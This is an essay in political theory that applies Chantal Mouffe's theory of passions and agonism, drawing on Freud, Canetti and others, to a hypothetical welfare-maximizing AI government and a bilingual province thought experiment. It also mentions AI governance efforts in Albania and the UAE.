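# Passions, group identity and the limits of government by a welfare-maximizing AI

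## The question, and the terms Mouffe's argument uses

Chantal Mouffe is a Belgian political theorist who writes about the sources of conflict in democracies and what institutions can do with it. Her main complaint about liberal political theory is that it treats citizens as individuals who either bargain over their interests or reason their way to agreement. She argues that this leaves out the passions, the shared feelings through which people come to see themselves as a "we" facing a "they". Mouffe aims the complaint at parties and other theorists, but it also bears on the newer idea that a capable enough artificial intelligence (AI) could govern by working out which policies leave people best off. If she is right about what moves people in politics, such a government might raise everyone's living standards and still face opposition that those gains would not calm.

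Consider an invented province of a hundred residents, where sixty speak one language and forty speak another. The two groups otherwise live much alike. An AI system runs the province well by the usual measures, since within a few years every resident has a higher income than before. But the system must also decide whether the public offices will work in the majority's language, the minority's, or both at extra cost. Tax forms, signs and clerks' greetings have to be in some language, and if the system makes no decision, the clerks will speak whatever language most of them already speak. Suppose the offices work only in the majority's language, and the forty object and keep objecting after their incomes have risen. Does an AI government have any answer to give them, and what happens if it has none?

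### Two objectives for an AI government

"AI government" here means a hypothetical arrangement in which an AI system chooses public policy by optimizing a stated objective. The objective matters most because it is the system's only basis for ranking policies. There are two obvious candidates for this objective.

Measured welfare is a number for how well people's lives go, such as income, health or self-reported life satisfaction. An AI government that maximizes measured welfare estimates how each language rule would change each resident's number, combines the results and picks the rule that scores highest. The language used in the offices counts only through its effects, such as the hours a minority speaker loses when she cannot follow the clerk, or the cost of hiring translators.

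Aggregated preferences are what individuals want, combined into one ranking of policies by a rule such as majority voting. People may state their preferences, or the system may infer them from behavior. Under this objective, the residents' views about the language count directly, whatever the effect on anyone's income, so the two objectives can recommend different policies. The forty might want bilingual offices even if the taxes to pay for them left everyone slightly poorer.

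The objectives' similarity matters more for Mouffe's argument than their differences. Each starts from facts about individual residents, either how they are doing or what they want, and includes groups only as totals of those facts.

No state appears to have handed policy over to a system of this kind. Albania has come closest in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the cabinet member in charge of public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", as Tirana Times reported. Opposition deputies challenged the presidential decrees behind the appointment, and the Constitutional Court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 without deciding the merits. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), an Albanian news report on the court's reasoning, the judges found that Diella is a platform without legal personality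 that helps to process tender data, and that the official who holds the legal power remains responsible for anything done through it. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who answers politically and legally for decisions. The agency that built Diella is itself under investigation over alleged bid-rigging, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported. Rama has also announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and in *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* he promises that anyone with doubts will be able to check the process by hand.

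The United Arab Emirates has brought AI nearer to policymaking. In April 2026 the government set out to move half of its sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, according to the state news agency WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026). In September the cabinet began using 32 AI assistants that assess policies and legislation and make recommendations, and it approved an AI-supported procedure for issuing decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). The government unveiled a platform called FedAI on 25 November, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Experts quoted in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) said that the assistants would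 not replace ministers' judgment or accountability. Statements like these show who holds formal authority, but they are weaker evidence of who decides in practice because they come from people taking part in the program.

### The two models Mouffe rejects

In *On the Political*, Mouffe (2005) argues that political questions require a choice between conflicting alternatives, so they are not technical issues that experts can solve. She thinks liberal theory has lost sight of this, which she traces to two models of democracy.

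The aggregative model treats politics as a compromise among competing forces. It assumes that individuals are rational and use politics to advance their own interests as far as they can. Mouffe describes it as the idea of the market applied to politics, with concepts borrowed from economics. The deliberative model, which draws on ethics, developed in reaction to this. Its supporters object to treating citizens as consumers and want free public discussion to produce a moral agreement that reasonable people could all accept. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is its best-known defender.

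Mouffe (2002), in *Politics and Passions*, her inaugural lecture at the University of Westminster, attributes both rival models to "rationalist, individualistic frameworks". By rationalism she means the belief that reason can in principle find a settlement that leaves nobody out. By individualism she means explaining politics entirely in terms of individuals, so that a collective identity such as "we who speak this language" is never recognized as a thing in its own right. The aggregative model plainly fits the second description. The deliberative model fits it less well, since people reason together in public, and here Mouffe relies more on a general claim about liberal thought than on a close reading of the deliberative theorists. She does show that they expect discussion to carry people beyond their group attachments. She quotes Habermas's warning that if questions of justice cannot rise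 above the self-understanding of competing ways of life, politics ends up looking like the politics of Carl Schmitt, the German jurist discussed below. Habermas offers this as a reason to believe that questions of justice can rise above it. Mouffe accepts that such conflicts run through political questions but denies that democracy suffers for it.

Mouffe sees liberalism as a family of views with no common essence. She criticizes its dominant tendency, and does not count Isaiah Berlin, Joseph Raz, John Gray or Michael Walzer as part of it.

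An AI government that optimizes aggregated preferences looks like the aggregative model with the bargaining automated. One that optimizes measured welfare goes further, because the system estimates residents' interests and they need not press them at all. Both applications are inferences, since Mouffe's opponents in these works are theorists and politicians, but her lecture offers a precedent. In it she criticizes the American philosopher John Rawls for holding up the US Supreme Court as the model of public reasoning, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin for thinking that judges settle a community's fundamental questions better than political argument does. She objects that both hand conflicts to a supposedly impartial body and leave citizens very little to fight over. An optimizer would be another such body. On her view, it would not help for the province's residents to discuss the language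 question before the system acts if the discussion aimed at a conclusion that no reasonable resident could reject.

### What Mouffe takes from Schmitt, and where she leaves him

Schmitt opposed liberal democracy and compromised himself with Nazism. Mouffe expects readers to find her use of him perverse, but answers that a theorist's intellectual force, not his moral qualities, should decide whether to engage with his work. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he proposed that a matter is political when it groups people into friends and enemies. In a passage Mouffe quotes, he says that religious, economic or ethical differences can all become political once they are strong enough to divide people in this way. In the province, the two languages might coexist for generations simply as the languages people speak at home. The difference becomes political in Schmitt's sense when it divides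 residents into camps that regard each other as enemies, and an office sign could be enough to cause this.

Mouffe draws two conclusions from this. First, politics concerns groups from the outset, so a theory built on individuals cannot describe it. Second, every consensus rests on an exclusion. Suppose the offices adopt the majority's language, and after thirty years everybody treats this as common sense. Somebody still decided it, and the decision ruled out an arrangement in which the forty would have felt at home. Mouffe uses the word "hegemony" for an order like this, which rests on power but which people take to be natural.

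Mouffe rejects Schmitt's conclusion that a democracy needs a homogeneous people and that the only legitimate pluralism is a pluralism of separate states. In the province, the forty would then have to assimilate, submit or find a state of their own. Mouffe proposes to think "with Schmitt against Schmitt". She keeps his view that hostility can break out along any line of difference, but she treats the friend–enemy relation as only one form that a division between groups can take. On her view, democracy's job is to bring about a different form.

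### Enemies, adversaries and competitors

Several of Mouffe's terms depend on that last step. "The political" is her name for the ever-present possibility of antagonism in human relations. "Politics" means the everyday practices and institutions that create some order despite that possibility. A we–they distinction is how a group separates itself from others. For Mouffe, every collective identity involves one, because an identity exists only through its difference from something outside it. The distinction need not be hostile, but she writes that it becomes so when the "we" perceive the "they" as putting their identity in question and threatening their existence. From then on, any difference between the groups can become a focus of the conflict. Her example is the breakup of Yugoslavia.

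Antagonism is a conflict between enemies who share no common ground. The province has an antagonism if the sixty regard a request for bilingual forms as disloyalty and the forty regard the offices as an occupying power. Agonism is a conflict between adversaries, who know that no rational solution will satisfy both sides but still accept each other's right to fight for their positions. An agonistic province might have a party for each language policy, both trying hard to win, with the loser free to try again at the next election.

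Mouffe distinguishes an adversary from a competitor, which she thinks is what liberals usually mean by "adversary". Competitors accept the existing distribution of power and fight over who will hold the top positions in it, as two parties would if both took majority-language offices for granted and campaigned on which of them could run the offices more cheaply. Adversaries disagree about the distribution itself. In the province, they would be fighting over whose language counts as the normal language of public life. Mouffe insists that one side in such a fight has to be defeated, because negotiation cannot resolve it. The hostility remains in what she calls a "sublimated" form, under procedures that both sides accept.

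An optimizer could settle a dispute between competitors over the cheaper way to run an office, perhaps better than an election would. Adversaries, however, disagree partly about what should count as a better office, and whoever wrote the AI government's objective has already answered that question.

Mouffe holds that adversaries need a common bond. They must share allegiance to the democratic principle of "liberty and equality for all" and agree on the institutions of democracy, while they go on disagreeing about what the principle means. This creates a difficulty for her, because the bond is itself a consensus and, by her own account, every consensus leaves somebody out. She accepts this, writing that consensus is necessary but must come with dissent, so she is closer to the liberals than her polemics suggest. Because adversaries need this bond, an AI government could not satisfy her simply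 by allowing more conflict. The conflict would have to go through procedures to which both groups in the province had given some loyalty.

### The argument in steps

Applied to an AI government, Mouffe's view yields the following argument.

1. Politics runs on passions, and not only on interests or reasons.
2. Passions bind people into a "we", and a "we" sets itself against a "they".
3. An AI government that optimizes measured welfare or aggregated preferences handles only individuals' scores or individuals' wants.
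4. So it leaves unanswered the demands that people make as members of a group, such as the demand of the forty that the offices speak to them in their own language.
5. So the passions behind those demands turn against the AI government.

Steps 1 and 2 are Mouffe's. Step 3 is about a welfare-maximizing AI, which she never discusses. How far it holds depends on the AI's objective, since a designer could try to include a group's rank or the respect it receives in what the AI maximizes.

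The move from step 3 to step 4 needs a premise that the list leaves out. A system that handles individuals' wants will register that each of the forty wants offices in her language. If the demand still goes unanswered, something in it must be lost when the system counts it as forty separate wants. Mouffe would say that the "we" is lost. In her account of voting, people act politically when they can identify with a collective identity that gives them an idea of themselves they can value, so a ballot expresses more than its holder's interests. The argument depends partly on whether a preference count really omits that element or only records it under another name.

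Step 5 rests on what may be called the displacement claim. Mouffe writes in her lecture that when people lack democratic positions to identify with, their passions have no democratic outlet. This, she argues, prepares the ground for politics built on national, religious or ethnic identity and for clashes over non-negotiable moral values. She presents this as a tendency. In *On the Political* she says that antagonistic conflicts are "less likely to emerge" where legitimate channels for dissent exist, so they may still emerge where those channels exist and may not emerge where they are missing.

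The displacement claim also predicts something a little different from step 5. It concerns hostility between groups, so the forty, unable to contest the language rule, might turn on the sixty and leave the AI government alone, or even look to it for protection. Mouffe says too much consensus also produces apathy, where people stop voting and lose interest. A province where the forty collect their higher incomes and stay out of public life would fit her theory about as well as one where they revolt. Deriving step 5 from her theory would require showing why the forty would direct their anger at the system that made the rule.

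## Passions and identification: what Mouffe takes from Freud and Canetti

The first two steps of the argument are that passions drive politics and that they bind people into a "we". Mouffe takes both mostly from Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, and Elias Canetti, a novelist who wrote a long study of crowds. Freud and Canetti disagree about what happens to a person in a group, and Mouffe uses only part of what each wrote. The strength of both steps depends on which parts she uses and how good the evidence for them is.

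### What counts as a passion

In *On the Political*, Mouffe uses "passions" for the "affective forces which are at the origin of collective forms of identifications". "Affective" means related to feeling, and identification is the process by which a person comes to see a group, a leader or a cause as part of who they are. By this definition, any feeling can be a passion if it helps turn separate people into a "we". For example, if a clerk in the province keeps a woman waiting and she is annoyed, her annoyance is an emotion. If she is annoyed because the clerks always keep "people like us" waiting, and her neighbors turn out to feel the same, the annoyance has started to work as a passion.

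People often ask Mouffe why she writes about passions and not emotions. In *The affects of democracy*, she replies that emotions usually attach to individuals, while politics always deals with collective identities. She grants that individuals can have passions too, but she prefers the word partly for its "more violent connotations", because it suggests a confrontation between groups. Division is therefore partly built into her definition, so observation could not reveal that passions in her sense divide people. It could show how much political feeling is of this kind, and how much is private worry or a general wish for things to go well.

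Mouffe contrasts passions with interests and moral concern, which she thinks are the only motives liberal theory recognizes in politics. In the province, a minority speaker has an interest in bilingual forms if they save her an hour at the tax office, and she would have that interest even if nobody else spoke her language. She has a moral reason to want them if she thinks officials anywhere should serve all residents equally well, a reason she could also give on behalf of strangers. She acts from a passion when she wants the forms because the language is "ours" and the offices treat "us" as guests. One person can have all three motives at once. Mouffe does not deny that interests and moral reasons move people, but she thinks they cannot explain how forty residents come to act as a group.

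### Where passions come from

Mouffe holds that nobody has an essential political identity, only identifications that people have formed and might have formed differently. On her view, then, groups do not come with fixed feelings that a government could only register. To explain how identifications form, she draws in the later essay on the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza and the twentieth-century philosopher of language Ludwig Wittgenstein.

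Mouffe takes from Spinoza a distinction between an affection (*affectio*), which is the state of a body insofar as another body is acting on it, and an affect (*affectus*). Spinoza also holds that each being has a *conatus*, a general striving to keep itself in existence. When something outside acts on a person, her striving takes the form of an affect, which moves her to desire something in particular and to act accordingly. For example, a minority speaker might hand in a form and have the clerk answer in a language she barely follows. The encounter is the affection, and the shame or anger that follows is the affect. The affect gives her a desire, possibly a new one, but the encounter alone does not determine what she desires. She might want a clerk who speaks her language, a move to another province, or children who speak only the majority's language and never have this trouble.

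Mouffe takes from Wittgenstein the idea that people acquire their beliefs and desires by taking part in "language games", which she calls discursive practices. These include speech and writing, but also any other activity in which doing something and meaning something are inseparable, so a queue at a public office, a party meeting or a national holiday would count. Mouffe places Spinoza's affections inside such practices. In her account, taking part in them affects people, and the common affects that result move them to desire and to act. A minority-language speaker who feels ashamed at the tax office will probably make something different of her shame if she then goes to a meeting about language rights than if she goes home alone.

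Similarly, Mouffe argues that people are loyal to democratic institutions because they have taken part in a democratic form of life, and that an intellectual proof of democracy's value would add little. She credits the American philosopher Richard Rorty with drawing this lesson from Wittgenstein. In *Wittgenstein, Political Theory and Democracy*, she also draws on Wittgenstein's insistence on respecting differences, which she thinks would make democratic theory more receptive to the many voices in a plural society.

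Two implications for an AI government seem to follow, though Mouffe draws neither. If loyalty grows out of taking part, a sound justification for the language rule would not by itself make people loyal to the system. And an AI government that optimizes aggregated preferences could not treat those preferences as settled before it acts, because the offices it runs help form them. After ten years of majority-language offices, the forty might want bilingual forms more strongly than before, or might no longer want them.

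Mouffe does not show how any actual practice produces a common affect. Spinoza's scheme describes one body acting on another, and does not explain why forty people who have each had a bad morning at the tax office should feel anything for each other. Mouffe relies on Freud to explain that.

### Freud on what holds a group together

Freud (1922), in *Group Psychology and the Analysis of the Ego*, starts from the French writer Gustave Le Bon's claim that people in a crowd acquire a sort of collective mind and behave as none of them would alone. Le Bon attributed this to the feeling of invincible power that comes with numbers, to the contagion of feelings, and above all to a suggestibility like that of a hypnotized person. Freud accepts much of the description but finds the explanation incomplete, because Le Bon does not identify what unites the members of a crowd, or who or what corresponds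 to the hypnotist.

Freud suggests that a group is held together by libido, his term for the energy of the instincts involved in everything people call love. Its core is sexual love, but he also includes self-love, love between parents and children, friendship, love for humanity and devotion to abstract ideas. He thinks of libido as a quantity, though he admits it cannot yet be measured. He first offers the idea that it binds groups as a supposition, with two "passing thoughts" in its favor. The first is that some power must hold a group together, and love seems the most likely one. The second is that when people give up their distinctiveness in a group, they seem to do so because they need to be in harmony with the others.

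He then examines two highly organized groups, the Catholic Church and the army. Outside pressure helps keep both together, since members often have no say in joining and face penalties for leaving. But Freud thinks both depend on the illusion that the head of the group, Christ in the Church and the commander-in-chief in the army, loves every member equally. Believers regard each other as brothers because they share the same tie to Christ, and soldiers become comrades through their commander in the same way.

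Freud's main evidence that emotional ties hold a group together is panic. An army that has calmly faced great danger may fall apart over something trivial. Freud infers that the soldiers have lost the ties that made danger seem small, so each now faces it alone. He cites a parody of the story of Judith and Holofernes, in which a soldier shouts that the general has lost his head and all the Assyrians run away. For the Church, he cites an English novel in which forged evidence against the resurrection sets off a wave of violent crime. His examples for both groups on which he builds his theory are therefore fictional. Soldiers might also flee a leaderless army, whether or not they loved the general, because nobody is left to coordinate the defense.

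Freud then considers the objection that shared interests might be enough to make people tolerate each other, without libido. He answers that such tolerance lasts only as long as the immediate advantage, but concedes that people who work together regularly form ties that go beyond what is profitable. If the sixty and the forty grew rich by working side by side, he would therefore expect some attachment to follow. It is less clear that he would expect it if a welfare-maximizing government raised each household's income separately.

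### One object and many members

Freud calls identification the earliest expression of an emotional tie. A small boy takes his father as his ideal and wants to be like him. Freud distinguishes this from choosing someone as an object of love, where one wants to *have* the person rather than *be* them. Identification is ambivalent from the beginning, because wanting to be like someone can turn into tenderness or into a wish to take their place.

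People can also identify with somebody they have no special feeling for, if they notice that they share an important quality. Freud's example is a girl at a boarding school who receives a letter from a secret love, becomes jealous and has a fit of hysterics. Some of her friends, who know about the letter, then have fits too. Freud thinks they would like a secret love affair themselves and put themselves in her position, and that their sympathy is a result of this, not the cause of their fits. He suspects that the members of a group are tied to one another in the same way, and that the quality they share is their tie to the leader.

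Freud explains the tie to the leader through what he calls the ego ideal, a part of the mind that observes and judges the rest, includes the conscience, and takes in the demands of parents and others. Someone who is dissatisfied with himself may still take satisfaction in his ideal. When a person is deeply in love, Freud argues, the loved one replaces the ideal. The lover stops criticizing himself, and whatever the loved one asks for seems right. Freud thinks a hypnotized person has the same relation to the hypnotist, and he describes hypnosis as a group with two members.

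In Freud's formula for a group, each member has put the same object in the place of the ego ideal, so the members identify with each other. In a company of soldiers, for example, each soldier puts the captain where his own standards used to be. This gives the soldiers a quality in common that matters to them more than most, so they identify with each other, and a recruit who arrived as a stranger becomes one of "us".

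Freud limits the formula to groups that have a leader and are not too highly organized. He writes that he has only replaced the riddle of the group with the riddle of hypnosis, which he cannot solve, and he reproaches himself for neglecting members' influence on each other. He also asks whether a group needs a leader. An idea or a widely shared wish might take the leader's place, and hatred of a particular person or institution might unite a group just as well as love.

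That last possibility matters for the province, because the forty have no leader. On Freud's account, their language could serve as the common object. This makes the worry that a count of preferences loses the "we" more definite. The count would record that each of the forty wants bilingual offices, but not that each identifies with the other thirty-nine, so that a clerk who is rude to one of them has insulted them all. The designer of an AI government could fairly reply that identification shows up in what people want. Someone who identifies with the forty will want the offices to treat the others well, and the system can count that too. The bond would escape the count only if it did something that no individual's wants reflected, and Freud gives no example of that. But his theory does suggest that the wants would rise and fall together, so a system that treated them as forty independent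 facts would misjudge how quickly they could change.

Freud also traces group members' concern for equal treatment to sibling rivalry. An older child would like to push a new baby aside, but the parents love both, and the older child cannot stay hostile without harming itself. It therefore identifies with the baby and insists that nobody be the favorite. Social justice, on this view, means denying ourselves things so that others must go without them as well. The demand for equality does not extend to the leader, whom the members want to be above them all. This story is speculative, but it describes people who compare their treatment with that of others, and raising everyone's income would not change those comparisons.

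### Aggression and satisfied needs

Freud's group psychology explains love within groups better than hostility between them. He observes that neighboring towns are jealous rivals and that closely related peoples keep each other at arm's length, and he suspects that people have a readiness for hatred whose source he cannot identify. He gives this readiness a central place in *Civilization and Its Discontents*, where he argues that aggressiveness is part of human instinct and constantly threatens civilized society with disintegration. The shared interest in work would not hold a society together, he writes, because "instinctual passions are stronger than reasonable interests". Societies therefore encourage identifications and forms of affection that have no sexual aim.

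Freud tests this view against communism. As he presents them, the communists think that people are naturally good and that private property has corrupted them. In their view, if everyone shared the wealth and had their needs met, nobody would have a reason to see anyone else as an enemy. Freud declines to judge the economics but calls the psychology an illusion. He argues that abolishing property would remove one instrument of aggression but leave others, including differences in power and influence. He thinks aggression is older than property, since it already existed in primitive times, when people owned very little, and it appears in young children.

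This passage is the closest Freud comes to the case of an AI government that maximizes measured welfare. Supporters of such a government might expect peace once it had satisfied people's needs, but Freud would predict that people would find other occasions for hostility, such as a dispute over the language of office signs. His evidence does not quite support this prediction. He cites the Huns, the Crusaders and the First World War, which show that people are capable of great cruelty. They do not show that people are about as hostile when their needs are met as when they are not, which he would have to show to refute the communists.

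Mouffe takes from Freud's *Civilization and Its Discontents* the idea that antagonism cannot be eliminated. She also quotes its remark that it is always possible to bind people together in love so long as others remain outside to receive their aggression, though whether every group needs such outsiders is open to dispute. She finds room for a more hopeful conclusion in Freud's view that opposition is not always enmity, but "is merely misused and made an occasion for enmity". Mouffe, rather than Freud, suggests that democratic institutions can help to disarm hostile impulses if they let adversaries fight openly. This depends on the hostility being of a kind that people can express through elections.

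### Canetti's crowd

In *Crowds and Power*, Canetti (1962) begins with the claim that people fear nothing more than the touch of the unknown. They shut themselves up in houses, avoid contact on buses and in restaurants, and expect an apology when a stranger brushes against them. Rank and property also keep people apart. Canetti thinks that someone high in a hierarchy enjoys his position, but that it does not make up for the freedom of movement he has lost. The fear turns into its opposite only in a dense crowd, where bodies press together, nobody notices any longer whose body is whose, and people feel relief.

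Canetti calls the decisive moment in a crowd the discharge, when everyone gets rid of their differences of rank, status and property and feels equal. He says that no crowd really exists until this happens. He also says that the discharge is based on an illusion, because afterwards people go home to their own beds and keep their possessions and their names. The feeling lasts only while new people keep joining, so an open crowd breaks up as soon as it stops growing.

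Canetti lists four attributes that all crowds have to some degree, and describes them as if the crowd had wishes of its own.

- **Growth.** A crowd tends to draw in everyone within reach, and no institution can be relied on to contain it forever.
- **Equality.** Differences between members cease to matter. Canetti goes as far as to claim that all demands for justice ultimately get their energy from this experience.
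- **Density.** Nothing may come between the members, and they never feel too close together.
- **Direction.** The members move towards a common goal, and a crowd that fears breaking up will accept almost any goal.

Crowds differ in which of these is strongest. A church congregation gives up growth for permanence, because it can return to the same building next week. A crowd at a football match is limited by the number of seats and the length of the match, and its members sit facing thousands of others who are as excited as they are. Canetti also quotes an early nineteenth-century traveler's account of a Maori haka with at least 350 performers, in which men and women, free people and slaves, danced without regard to rank. Their equality comes from leaping, stamping and rolling their eyes at the same instant.

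Mouffe finds in this material a drive towards individuality and distinctiveness, and another that makes people want to lose themselves "in a moment of fusion with the masses". She most values Canetti's view that the pull of the crowd is part of the human make-up and will not fade as societies modernize. She contrasts this with theorists who see mass movements as a return of something archaic. The obvious example is Le Bon, who wrote that a man in a crowd descends several rungs on the ladder of civilization. Aizman, in a magazine essay on Canetti, sets this remark beside a Boston police union newsletter that compared the Occupy protesters of Dewey Square to seagulls and pigeons looking for a free meal.

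Canetti's claims are hard to check because he describes scenes and quotes travelers and historians without looking for cases that would count against him. Commuters on a full train are densely packed, for example, yet most of them feel no relief. Canetti could answer that they are not a crowd because the discharge has not occurred, but that makes his claim true by definition. His descriptions make it believable that many people enjoy losing themselves in a crowd, but they don't show how many people need to, or how often.

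### Leaders, and what Mouffe leaves out

*Diálogo sobre as massas, o medo e a morte* (Canetti and Adorno, 2017), a Portuguese translation of a much older conversation, begins with Canetti's differences from Freud. The philosopher Theodor Adorno tells Canetti that his views often differ greatly from Freud's and that he criticizes Freud severely, but Adorno thinks both men wanted to add something the established sciences had forgotten.

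Freud and Canetti differ most plainly over the leader. Freud thinks a group cannot be understood without its leader, and he complains that other writers treat the leader as an accident. Canetti describes a crowd forming without one. A few people are standing about, and suddenly the street is full of people who cannot explain why they came but are drawn to where most people are. Freud also thinks equality begins as envy, while Canetti sees it as a happiness that people have felt in crowds and want to feel again. Speziale argues that the gap between them is smaller than it looks, because in Canetti's work, too, love draws the crowd towards something other than itself.

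Freud's and Canetti's groups also differ in how long they last, which matters more for the province. The church and army Freud describes last for generations, and their members remain members when they are alone, whereas Canetti's open crowd may last an afternoon. The forty minority speakers live in separate houses and spend most of the day apart, so their connection looks more like Freud's bond than Canetti's fusion. Canetti would be a better guide to what happens if they all gather outside the tax office.

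Mouffe concludes from Freud and Canetti that the need for collective identification "will never disappear", even in very individualistic societies. But she does not distinguish the wish to lose oneself in a crowd from attachment to a political group, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. Canetti himself points out how well modern sport serves the wish for crowds, since spectators can shout for two hours and look forward to the next match. Freud calls the mockery between neighboring peoples a convenient and relatively harmless outlet for aggression. An AI government could allow such outlets and hope that they were enough. To show that they would not be, Mouffe needs a reason why people would want *political* identities, and neither Freud nor Canetti supplies one.

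She also leaves out a good deal of Freud. In *On the Political* she keeps the libidinal bond, the aggressive instinct and the idea that a bond within a group can turn into hostility towards others. In the later essay she adds that libidinal energy is malleable, so that different kinds of politics can attach it to different objects. *On the Political* omits the ego ideal, the leader and Freud's conjecture that groups revive a primal horde under a despotic male. Freud admitted that this conjecture was only a hypothesis, and one critic had called it a "Just-So Story".

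Mouffe leaves out Freud's leader, which suits a theorist of democracy because Freud's groups consist of equals who want a single superior to rule them. But in Freud's account, members come to identify with each other through the leader, so Mouffe has to put something else in the leader's place. She proposes a clear choice between political positions around which people can gather. Freud allows for this when he suggests that an idea can take the leader's place, but he left it as a question. The answer affects what to expect of an AI government. If groups need someone to love, an optimizer has a difficulty that a popular prime minister does not, unless people can form such an attachment to an AI system. If an idea is enough, the system would only need to stand for something that both language groups valued.

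### Enjoyment

Mouffe also draws on Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who reworked Freud, to explain why identifications last. Lacan used the word *jouissance*, or enjoyment, for a satisfaction that a person gets from an attachment and that is partly rooted in the body. Mouffe cites the political theorist Yannis Stavrakakis, who argues that social and political identifications persist because they provide this satisfaction. She also cites the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek on nationalism. In his account, a nation is held together by a shared relation to something that its members can only describe as "our way of life". Any group enjoys less than it would like, and a convenient explanation is that another group has stolen its enjoyment. Members come to hate another group when they see it as threatening or stealing that enjoyment.

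This would help explain a reaction among the sixty that their interests do not explain. Bilingual forms cost them very little, yet some might feel that adding a second language had spoiled the offices. The idea's weakness is that a theorist can attribute any lasting attachment to enjoyment, and Mouffe suggests no way to tell whether the enjoyment is there except by noticing that the attachment has lasted.

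### Voting as identification

Mouffe's theory of passions comes closest to being testable in her claim that people express more than their interests when they vote. She adds that parties need to offer voters identities that help them make sense of their experiences and give them hope. When the parties converge on the center, she argues, people no longer have opposed camps to identify with, and turnout falls.

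Mouffe supports this with the decline in turnout she observed in the early 2000s and presents no data on individual voters. The decline also fits the view she opposes, that people vote from interest. If two parties have nearly the same policies, voters who care only about their own interests gain little from one winning rather than the other, so they might as well stay at home.

The interest view also has trouble explaining why people vote. A single ballot almost never decides an election, so a person who wanted only better policies would have little reason to cast one. But this does not show that people vote out of identification, since many might do so from a sense of civic duty, which is closer to the moral concern that Mouffe attributes to the deliberative model.

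To tell the explanations apart, we would need cases where they predict different behavior. Examples would be voters who keep working for a party whose policies cost them money, or who become more active when their party faces humiliation, even though what they stand to gain hasn't changed. In the province, it would support Mouffe's claim if minority speakers who never visit the offices voted on the language question as eagerly as those who go every week. Without such evidence, her claim is plausible and probably describes some voters well, but we can't conclude that identification outweighs interest for most of them. Step 1 needs that stronger claim to be an objection to a government that serves voters' interests.

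### Reason and passion

Mouffe's proposal would be in trouble if passions did not respond to reasons. She wants enemies to become adversaries, which requires them to accept that their opponents have a legitimate claim, and it is hard to see how anyone could accept this without making a judgment. She writes so much against rationalism, though, that she can seem to set passion against reason. In the later essay she says that people become loyal to democratic values "not through rational argumentation" but through practices.

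*Theorising agonistic emotions* (Mihai, 2014) develops this objection from a position sympathetic to Mouffe. Mihai agrees that passions cannot be removed from politics and that theorists who ignore them will not understand nationalism or racism, but she finds Mouffe's account of them "rather schematic". Because Mouffe asks that passions support democratic aims, she must already assume that they can change and that social life partly forms them. Mihai wants this assumption made explicit. She argues that passions have to be at least partly open to judgment, persuasion and reflection, and that citizens have to be partly responsible for how they express them.

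Mihai supports her argument with cognitivist theories of emotion, which hold that an emotion includes an evaluation of something in the world. The cognitivists she draws on distinguish reason as a general capacity for thought from reason as careful reflection. An angry person has usually not reflected carefully, but she has interpreted and judged something, and she could change her mind about it. Mihai concentrates on hope, which moves people towards something, and indignation, which is a reaction against something, because Mouffe stresses their importance for collective action.

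Mihai also objects to two of Mouffe's words. "Passion" suggests passivity, and people have long used it to dismiss feeling as irrational and disruptive, the attitude Mouffe wants to overcome. "Taming" passions sounds like disciplining citizens, which is an odd aim for a democrat who regards them as active participants in a contest. Mouffe prefers "passions" because she wants a collective word that suggests conflict. But Mihai's point about "taming" is harder to answer, because the word leaves it unclear who does the taming.

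Mouffe answers the broader charge in *On the Political*, where she says that democratic politics should stop "opposing interests to sentiments and reason to passions" and should offer identifications that support democratic practices. Mihai acknowledges that Mouffe keeps a role for reasoned argument, rejecting only the view that it is the sole legitimate way to take part in politics. The account of practices in *The affects of democracy*, in which meaning and feeling arise together in what people do, partly explains how passions form. It offers much less explanation of how a person might revise a passion after hearing a good reason, and the route to change that Mouffe describes is joining a different practice.

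Mihai's version is easier to believe, and it makes the argument against an AI government less sweeping. If the forty's indignation contains a judgment, such as that the offices treat them as guests in their own province, facts and reasons can affect it. They might be less indignant on learning that the rule was temporary, or that the system had considered bilingual offices and postponed them to pay for a hospital that both groups use. An AI government could give such explanations, perhaps with more patience than a minister. Some of the forty would still say that the hospital does not address their complaint, however clearly the budget was explained, because they had asked to be treated as people who belong there.

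## Whether every "we" needs a "they"

The forty minority speakers who want the offices to treat them as people who belong speak as a "we". Step 2 of the argument adds that a "we" sets itself against a "they", and much of the case against an AI government depends on this claim. If the forty need only a language and some habits of their own, an optimizer could probably accommodate them. If they need opponents, a policy that ended their quarrel with the sixty would remove part of what holds them together and give them a reason to start another.

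In *On the Political*, Mouffe moves quickly between three claims:

- An identity needs a difference from something else.
- A political group needs a "they", meaning other people from whom its members set themselves apart.
- Any "they" can become an enemy.

Somebody could accept one of these and reject the other two, so each needs its own argument.

### An identity needs a difference

Mouffe relies here on the idea of the "constitutive outside", which is something outside a thing without which it could not be what it is. "Uphill", for example, means nothing to someone who has no idea of "downhill". Henry Staten proposed the term to cover several themes in the work of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. One is *différance* (a deliberate misspelling), by which Derrida meant roughly that a sign gets its meaning from its differences from other signs, and so never carries its complete meaning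 within itself.

People often arrange such differences as a hierarchy. Mouffe's examples are form and matter, black and white, and man and woman. In the province, the clerks might call the majority-language form "the form" and the other one "the translated form". The majority's version then seems to need no description, although it is the standard only in relation to the other version.

A description that fits everyone picks out no group, so every "we" must leave some people out. This is hard to dispute, but it shows only that a group has non-members. The members of a choir may never think about the people who don't sing in it. Their repertoire, their rehearsals and their complaints about the conductor would keep them together even if nobody else in town had heard of them.

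Mouffe draws a stronger conclusion from this point. She writes that affirming a difference is a precondition for any identity, and immediately restates this as "the perception of something 'other'" that forms the identity's exterior. But the choir differs from non-members whether or not anyone perceives the difference, and what a group differs from need not be a group, or even a person. Abizadeh's main objection to Mouffe, in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?* (2005), is that she confuses difference, in Derrida's sense, with alterity, the otherness of another self or people.

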